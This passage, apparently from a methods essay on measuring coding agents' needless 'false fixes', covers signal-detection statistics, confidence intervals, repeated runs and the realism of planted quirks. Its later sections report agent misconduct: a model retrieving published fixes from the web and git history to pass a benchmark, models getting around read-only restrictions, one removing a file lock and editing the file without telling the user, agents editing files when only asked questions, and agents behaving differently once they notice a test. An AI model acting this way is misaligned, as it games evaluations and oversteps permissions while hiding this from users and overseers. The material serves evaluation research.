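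A comparison of warning filters shows the ranking flip with real data. Bug-scanning tools produce many false alarms, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests systems for discarding them. The test set has 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 160 are false alarms and 40 are confirmed bugs. In two of the systems, BugLens and the agent Codex, a language model decides whether to keep a warning. In EVIDENT, which Li and colleagues built, the model only writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code. An analyser then examines that program across its possible inputs, and EVIDENT discards the warning only if the analyser rules out the error.

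With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the results were:

| System | False alarms kept (of 160) | Confirmed bugs discarded (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 36 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding bugs | 37 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens | 33 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 58 | 0 | 71.0% |

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy because accuracy gives the same weight to keeping a false alarm and discarding a bug. It keeps 25 more false alarms than BugLens and discards 14 fewer bugs, so it is the better filter if losing a bug is more than 25 ÷ 14, or about 1.8, times as bad as checking a false alarm. That is almost certainly true for flaws in an operating system. The threshold depends on the ratio of false alarms to bugs, though. With 4,000 false alarms, 40 bugs and the same error rates, EVIDENT would keep 625 more false alarms than BugLens, and losing a bug would have to be about 45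 times as bad as checking a false alarm for EVIDENT to be the better filter.

In the two Codex rows, when the agent was told to avoid discarding bugs, it kept seven more bugs and only one more false alarm, which raised d′ from 0.88 to 1.33. A warning can therefore make an agent better at telling bugs from false alarms, as well as more cautious.

A low miss count can also be misleading. BugLens discarded 14 bugs with GPT-5.5 and only four with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, but with GPT-5.4 mini it also kept 132 of the 160 false alarms.

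A language-model filter and human reviewers had both missed one of the confirmed bugs. The driver's code looks safe because it checks that a number is no greater than 16 before using it as a loop limit. But a very large negative number passes the check, then becomes 17 when the program stores it in a smaller integer type, and the loop writes past the end of its memory. If evaluators heavily penalize false fixes, they reward agents for leaving code alone, and those agents may miss bugs like this one more often.

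Evaluators should choose the weights for false fixes and missed bugs before they see any results, or they could pick weights that favour one agent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* recommends registering both the weights and the expected share of wrong patches in advance. If the right weights are unknown, evaluators can report the break-even ratio and let readers apply their own weights.

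### When d′ is unreliable

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs, so its H is 100%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates, as described in the psychology study *Search efforts and face recognition*. EVIDENT's H becomes 40.5 ÷ 41, or 98.8%, and its F becomes 58.5 ÷ 161, or 36.3%, which gives a d′ of 2.60. The same correction gives BugLens a d′ of 1.19.

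The corrected value depends partly on the number of items. If EVIDENT had kept 400 out of 400 bugs with the same false-alarm rate, its d′ would be 3.37. Similarly, an agent that breaks none of 200 quirks gets a higher d′ than one that breaks none of 20. Evaluators should apply the correction to every agent and compare only agents that were tested on the same number of quirks and bugs.

A deeper problem is the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small, older models that answered trivia questions. Instead of suspicion, it measured the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, with one curve for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The widths differed in all 42 combinations of model, question set and settings.

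Suppose the same is true of suspicion about code, with quirks having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and bugs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. With a threshold of 1, the agent edits 73% of the bugs and 16% of the quirks, so the formula gives a d′ of 1.6. With a threshold of 2, it edits 50% of the bugs and 2.3% of the quirks, and the formula gives 2.0. Changing only the threshold therefore raises d′, which makes the agent seem better at telling bugs from quirks.

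An alternative measure, d_a, allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)),

where s is the standard deviation for quirks divided by the one for bugs. In this example s is 0.6, and d_a is 1.46 at both thresholds.

To estimate s, however, evaluators need H and F at two or more thresholds, and running an agent under a single prompt gives only one pair. They could use several prompts that encourage different levels of caution, but a prompt may change the agent's sensitivity as well as its threshold. Cacioli found a similar problem with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it moved the threshold and also changed how well the models' confidence separated correct from incorrect answers.

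Evaluators can also collect confidence ratings. After the agent has finished, they show it each odd construct it read and ask how likely that construct is to be a bug. Treating 50%, 70% and 90% as successive thresholds gives three pairs of rates from one run. The ratings may not match what the agent did during the run, so evaluators should check that it edited the constructs it rates as likely bugs. If only one pair of rates is available, they should publish H and F next to d′, and treat small differences in d′ between an agent that edits readily and one that edits rarely as inconclusive.

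### FixedBench recalculated

The results for FixedBench's repaired and partly repaired tasks allow a rough calculation of d′ and c. Gloaguen and colleagues did not publish these measures. The values below come from applying the formulas to their abstention rates, with F as the share of repaired tasks in which the agent edited code and H as the share of partly repaired tasks in which it did:

| Model | Prompt | F | H | d′ | c |
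|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% | −0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Change nothing if the bug is absent | 11.5% | 6.4% | −0.32 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change nothing if the bug is absent | 19.5% | 18.7% | −0.03 | 0.87 |

Telling the agents they could stop raised the criterion (c) for both models, but d′ stayed slightly below zero. A negative d′ means the agents edited the repaired code more often than the code that still needed work. On these figures, the prompt made the agents edit less but didn't make them better at recognising when an edit was needed. The exact values of c deserve little weight, because an agent that can't separate the two groups has no meaningful midpoint from which to measure c. Fukui treats c as uninterpretable when d′ is zero or below.

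However, the two sets of tasks are not matched. The partly repaired set contains only bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. These bugs are probably harder than average, and this difference could explain the negative d′. Also, F measures the rate of needless edits to ordinary code, not the rate of false fixes.

The agents look much better if H comes from the original, unrepaired bugs. They must have edited at least as many of those bugs as they repaired, so with only the bug report, d′ was at least 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.97 for Sonnet. With the prompt that allowed them to stop, it was at least 1.60 and 1.46. Because these are lower limits, they don't show how much the prompt improved sensitivity. But the same agents under the same prompts can seem either unable to tell good code from bad or fairly skilled at it, depending on which bugs supply H, a choice evaluators can avoid by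 using matched pairs.

### When an agent repairs the same code repeatedly

All these rates describe a single pass, but an unattended agent may go over the same code every night. If it has a 10% chance of deleting the late fee's "+ 1" on each pass, and nobody restores it, the "+ 1" has a 35% chance of still being there after ten passes.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured what happens when a model repeatedly checks a program for bugs. It used 20 programming-contest problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some faulty. On every turn, the model saw the current program without its history and fixed any bugs it thought it had found. In one set-up it replaced a single passage per turn, and in the other it rewrote the whole file. Hidden tests then determined whether the program was correct.

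The repair rate is the chance that a faulty program is correct after the next turn. The damage rate is the chance that a correct program is faulty after the next turn. If these rates stay constant, they determine the share of programs that will be correct in the long run. Let p be the share that is correct now. After another turn, the share is

p × (1 − damage) + (1 − p) × repair.

It stops changing when the programs being damaged and repaired balance, which happens at

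p = repair ÷ (repair + damage).

The table gives the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at a temperature of zero. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the two rates, and the last column applies this formula to them:

| Edit style | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage per turn | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| One passage per turn | Faulty | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
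| Whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Whole file | Faulty | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |

In the first row, a set of programs that all start out correct would fall to about 27% correct after five turns. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did worse when it replaced one passage at a time. Starting from correct programs, it had a repair rate of 4.1% and a damage rate of 42.4%, which would leave about 9% of programs correct in the long run.

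These long-run shares are rough. A two-state model (correct or faulty) should end up at the same share wherever it starts, but the whole-file figures are 20% and 58%. The programs evidently differ in how easily the language model damages or repairs them. Many runs also stopped changing or fell into a loop. In one loop, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, supposedly to correct the length of a piece of text, then restored the "+ 1" on the next turn for much the same reason.

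Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a way to suppress the edits. They compared Qwen's internal activations on programs it confidently judged buggy with those on programs it confidently judged clean, and used the difference as a "bugginess" direction. When they subtracted some of this direction while the model ran, it stopped editing, which left every correct program intact but every faulty program unrepaired. In a separate demonstration with a stronger setting, they gave the model a program that printed "Hello, Word!", and it described the text as correct.

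Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and neither could run the programs or consult a specification. Current agents can do both and would probably cause less damage per turn. Even so, if evaluators expect an agent to work on a repository repeatedly, they should run it several times in a row on the same copy and record H and F after each pass.

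## How many quirks are needed and whether the result carries over to real work

An agent that makes 20 false fixes on 200 quirks has a measured false-fix rate of 10%. Another 200 quirks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different rate, so evaluators should report a range. For a rate p measured on n quirks, the ends of the 95% Wilson interval are

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n).

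If an agent wrongly fixes 20 out of 200 quirks, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate is 6.6% to 14.9%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many quirks.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), understates the uncertainty in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulated tests with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The formula is useless when an agent makes no false fixes, because the interval then has zero width. A result of no false fixes on 60 quirks is compatible with a true rate near 5%, because an agent with a 5% rate would break none of 60 independent quirks in 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, of tests. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 quirks with no false fixes.

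None of these intervals allows for wrong labels, which can be common, as the weak agreement between *PROBE*'s two label reviews suggests.

### Several quirks in one repository

The formulas above assume that the quirks are independent, but quirks in the same repository share its documentation, tests and style. An agent that finds the documents folder may get all ten right. The usual correction divides the number of quirks by the design effect,

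1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of quirks per repository and r is the correlation between them. With ten quirks per repository and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 200 quirks carry the information of about 71. The interval around 10% widens to about 5% to 19%.

More repositories help much more than extra quirks in the same ones:

| Repositories | Quirks in each | Total quirks | Equivalent number of independent quirks |
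|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 167 |

If quirks in the same repository have a correlation of 0.2, 20 repositories can never be worth more than 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 independent quirks, however many the evaluators plant. The 0.2 is an assumption, and evaluators would have to estimate the actual correlation from a pilot because nobody has published a figure for quirks. For comparison, most correlations within groups of students lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Even a low correlation can require a large correction if the groups are big. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

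Evaluators can also resample whole repositories, which avoids having to estimate the correlation. They draw 20 repositories at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculate the false-fix rate for that draw. They do this 10,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the rates. Each draw must keep all copies of a repository together.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) used this method to compare two set-ups on SWE-bench Verified. One resolved 17.2 percentage points more tasks than the other, and resampling the 11 repositories gave an interval of 9.6 to 20.1. That set-up did better in six repositories and tied in the other five, but a test that counted each repository once fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0625). Resampling also needs a reasonable number of repositories, since Bowyer and colleagues found that it produces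 intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small.

### Repeated runs

The same agent can keep a quirk in one run and break it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one configuration of Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero.

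Most tasks nevertheless have the same outcome each time. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs and found a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 between attempts at the same task. If the correlation for false fixes is similar, say 0.75, running an agent five times on each of 200 quirks measures its overall rate only as precisely as running it once on each of 250. Evaluators who want that overall rate should therefore add new quirks before repeating old ones, and they shouldn't count 1,000 runs on 200 quirks as 1,000 independent results.

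Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two conditions on the same quirks, because differences between the quirks then largely cancel out and much of the remaining variation is random variation between runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

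Repeated runs also show how often an agent breaks a quirk at least once. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The "at least once" figure matters for false fixes because one unnoticed edit is enough to change every later invoice.

### Comparing marked and unmarked copies

Suppose evaluators test an agent on 200 quirks twice, once with a neutral comment and once with a label that gives the reason. The agent breaks 30 quirks (15%) with the neutral comment and 18 (9%) with the label:

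| | Broken with label | Kept with label |
|---|---|---|
| Broken with neutral comment | 12 | 18 |
| Kept with neutral comment | 6 | 164 |

McNemar's test uses only the 24 quirks whose outcome changed. If the label made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 6,

which gives a p-value of 0.014. If the evaluators ignored the pairing and compared 30 out of 200 with 18 out of 200, they would get 0.065 and probably miss the effect.

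*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test and recommends the "mid-p" version, which is easy to calculate and never exceeded the intended 5% rate of false positives in 9,595 scenarios. In this example, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.015 and the "exact" version gives 0.023. The exact version is too cautious, so it misses more real effects.

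Even 200 pairs may be too few. If the label really cuts the rate from 15% to 9% and changes as many outcomes as in the table, evaluators need about 260 independent pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. Larger effects need far fewer pairs. In the examples by Fagerland and colleagues, a difference of 25 percentage points required 43 pairs on average.

The ordinary test treats the pairs as independent. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted version for grouped pairs. For each repository, let d be the number of quirks that the agent broke only with the neutral comment, minus the number it broke only with the label. When every repository has the same number of quirks, the adjusted statistic is

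(sum of d)² ÷ (sum of d²).

The d values in the example add up to 12. If 12 repositories contribute one each, the statistic is 144 ÷ 12 = 12, which is strong evidence that the label works. If two repositories contribute six each, it is 144 ÷ 72 = 2, with a p-value of 0.16. In that case, the label may have helped only because of something unusual about those two repositories.

Comparing all five levels of the evidence ladder with each other takes ten comparisons, so some differences may look significant by chance. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared every pair among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. McNemar's test found significant differences in 194 of the 435 pairs before the correction and 41 after it. It found none between the 29 pairs of neighbours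 in the ranking, even without the correction. A false-fix leaderboard with 200 quirks would probably have the same difficulty telling agents apart. However, a non-significant difference does not prove that two agents are equally good.

### Are planted quirks like natural ones?

A precise false-fix rate may still be a poor guide to real work, partly because it is measured per quirk encountered rather than per task. If one task in 20 leads an agent to a quirk, a false-fix rate of 10% means one false fix in 200 tasks. Nobody has measured how often agents encounter quirks in real projects.

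Planted quirks may be more crowded than natural ones. To check whether this matters, evaluators can test the late fee in one copy of the repository where it is the only planted item and in another with seven more. If the agent deletes the "+ 1" more often in the crowded copy, its rate there overstates the risk in a normal repository.

Planted quirks may also be stranger than those in real projects. Evaluators can include some quirks mined from real projects and compare how often agents break mined and invented quirks that reviewers rated equally suspicious. If agents break 20% of the invented quirks and 8% of the mined ones, the 8% figure is the better guide to real work. The requests should be realistic too. Epoch AI describes an internal test set at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, with tasks taken from users' real coding sessions.

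An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, which would lower its false-fix rate. Evaluators can search the logs for remarks about being tested and ask reviewers to tell repositories with planted quirks from untouched ones. But an agent can notice a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't notice.

Once evaluators publish their quirks, the repositories and answers may end up in training data. A later model could then keep the late fee because it remembers the answer, not because it consulted the contract. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of memory in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behaviour. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0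 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks newer than the models, the same changes made the agents work longer but did not lower their success rates. Added difficulty alone therefore does not explain the fall, and the models had probably relied partly on memory.

The same method would work for quirks as long as evaluators don't rewrite the quirk itself, which could make it look ordinary. Renaming and reordering are safe if reviewers still find the quirk equally suspicious. Evaluators should also keep a private set of similar quirks. If new models improve on the published set but not on the private one, leakage is the likely cause.

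### What to do with the version history

A careful agent should look through the version history, where a 2019 commit message explaining the "+ 1" is legitimate evidence. But if the latest commit added eight odd lines to eight files, the agent can tell from the history which lines the evaluators planted.

Agents do use such shortcuts. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports Cursor's analysis of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. An auditing agent read each run without knowing whether it had succeeded. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the published fix or the repaired file on the web. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history, which still contained later commits. Of its successful repairs, 63% used a retrieved fix.

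Cursor then replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except for installing software packages. The table shows how success rates on SWE-bench Pro changed:

| Model | Open history and web | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point. Opus 4.8's score fell much less than one might expect from the 63%, so the model could probably have worked out many of the retrieved fixes itself. The experiment closed both routes at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Jain also notes that agents looked for shortcuts more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

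The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar precaution, in which the repository has a single "base" commit during the task and its original history is restored for scoring. This suits bug-fixing benchmarks, but it would remove evidence that a test for false fixes needs. Jain acknowledges that some tests should leave the history available because using a project's context is part of the task.

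A rewritten history could keep the reasons and hide the planting:

1. Start from the project's real history and remove everything after the chosen date, including other branches and deleted commits that are still recoverable.
2. Insert each quirk into an old commit where it could plausibly have originated. The "+ 1" belongs in the commit that first calculated late fees.
3. Replay the later commits on top, so that the line looks as old as the code around it.
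4. Put the reason in the commit message only in the copies that should contain that evidence. In the others, use a neutral message.
5. Insert the planted bugs in the same way, in commits of similar age and size.
6. Block the web except for package downloads, because a public copy of the project would show which lines are new.

Evaluators can check a history for accidental clues by removing all the reasons from it and asking an agent to identify the planted lines and separate quirks from bugs. If the agent does either better than one that sees only the code, the history still contains clues. No published study has tried this procedure.

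### Continuing real sessions

Evaluators can start from a real session instead of building a convincing repository from scratch. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 recorded sessions between developers and Claude Code. They cut each one partway through and gave the first part to another model as if it were that model's own work. An auditor model then played the user and invented the results of the tested model's commands, steering the session towards a chosen situation. Judges scored only what happened after the cut.

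The continuations looked about as realistic as their original sessions. A judge chose the more realistic of two sessions, one of which was always a held-out real session. It chose the continuations 42% of the time, their original sessions 43%, and scenarios that an auditor had invented from scratch 29%. The agent voiced some suspicion of a test in five of 900 continuations and one of 100 untouched sessions.

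Each of three models faced three situations in all 100 sessions. In one, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. The models edited files anyway in 6 to 31 sessions, and Kimi K3 did so most often. In another, the file the model needed to edit was read-only, and the models tried to get around the restriction in 87 to 94 sessions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited such workarounds, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried one, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

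A read-only file is similar to a quirk, because an agent can mistake a deliberate restriction for a fault. In one run, Terra found a file that someone had marked as unchangeable, removed the mark, edited the file and never told the user.

But continuation audits cannot yet measure false fixes. The auditor makes up the command results and has no full copy of the code, so no hidden test can check whether the late fee is still four days. The auditor also sometimes failed to create the intended opportunity. Lim and Neo say future audits could use the real code, because the session records are linked to saved versions of it. Evaluators could then plant a quirk in one file of the saved version and resume the session just before the agent opens that file.

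### Generating scenarios automatically

A fixed set of scenarios, like the one in the Overeager-Gen benchmark, may be too easy for one agent and too hard for another. In the later *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate scenarios automatically and choose among them based on each agent's behavior. In one scenario, the user asks for a database migration, and the agent copies a live password into the migration file.

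SNARE builds scenarios by combining 24 kinds of overeager act with five ways of expressing permission, ten task templates and a collection of starting files. The researchers removed duplicates and scenarios that failed any of seven checks, leaving 1,000. One check required that a cautious agent could complete the task, and another that the scenario could distinguish cautious agents from overeager ones.

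The program then uses Thompson sampling to decide which scenarios to run. For each of the 120 combinations of act and permission, it keeps a probability distribution over how often the agent oversteps. It draws a random value from each distribution, runs scenarios from the combinations with the highest values and updates the distributions with the results. Combinations where the agent often oversteps therefore get more runs, but every kind of act gets at least 15 of the 500 runs per agent.

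Agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs with four agent programs and five models. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI running GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands running GLM-5. The agent program accounted for 56% of the explained variation and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two. If false fixes follow the same pattern, a rate measured in Claude Code may not apply to the same model in OpenHands.

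The researchers call 19.51% an elicitation rate, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Suppose an agent breaks 5% of arithmetic quirks and 40% of timing quirks. A test with equal numbers of each gives 22.5%, but a sampler that spends 80% of its runs on timing quirks gives 33%. Evaluators could correct this by weighting the two kinds equally. SNARE's other adjustment, which adds text or files that pressure the agent to overstep, would be harder to correct for.

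SNARE's scorer also counts any unrequested file as overeager, even one the user would have accepted. A version of SNARE for false fixes would need a behavioural check for each quirk. It could combine kinds of quirk, markers and requests to find an agent's weak points. Evaluators could then measure the false-fix rate on a separate random sample.

### A baseline from human developers

A false-fix rate of 10% would be worrying if experienced developers broke 1% of the same quirks, but much less so if they broke 15%. A human baseline would also identify unfair items. If most developers read the contract and still delete the "+ 1", the contract is probably unclear.

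There seems to be no human baseline for how often people change deliberately odd code. The closest study is by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It asked maintainers of three projects to review agents' patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, along with the original human repairs. Their reviews give a human standard only for whether a patch is good enough to merge.

Evaluators could obtain a baseline by hiring developers who have never seen the repositories and giving them the same requests, tools and evidence as the agents. Each developer should see only one version of any quirk. A second group who know the projects well would show how much familiarity helps. Results from the same developer are correlated, as are results from the same repository. If 20 developers each encountered ten quirks and the correlation were again 0.2, their 200 results would be equivalent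 to at most 71 independent ones.
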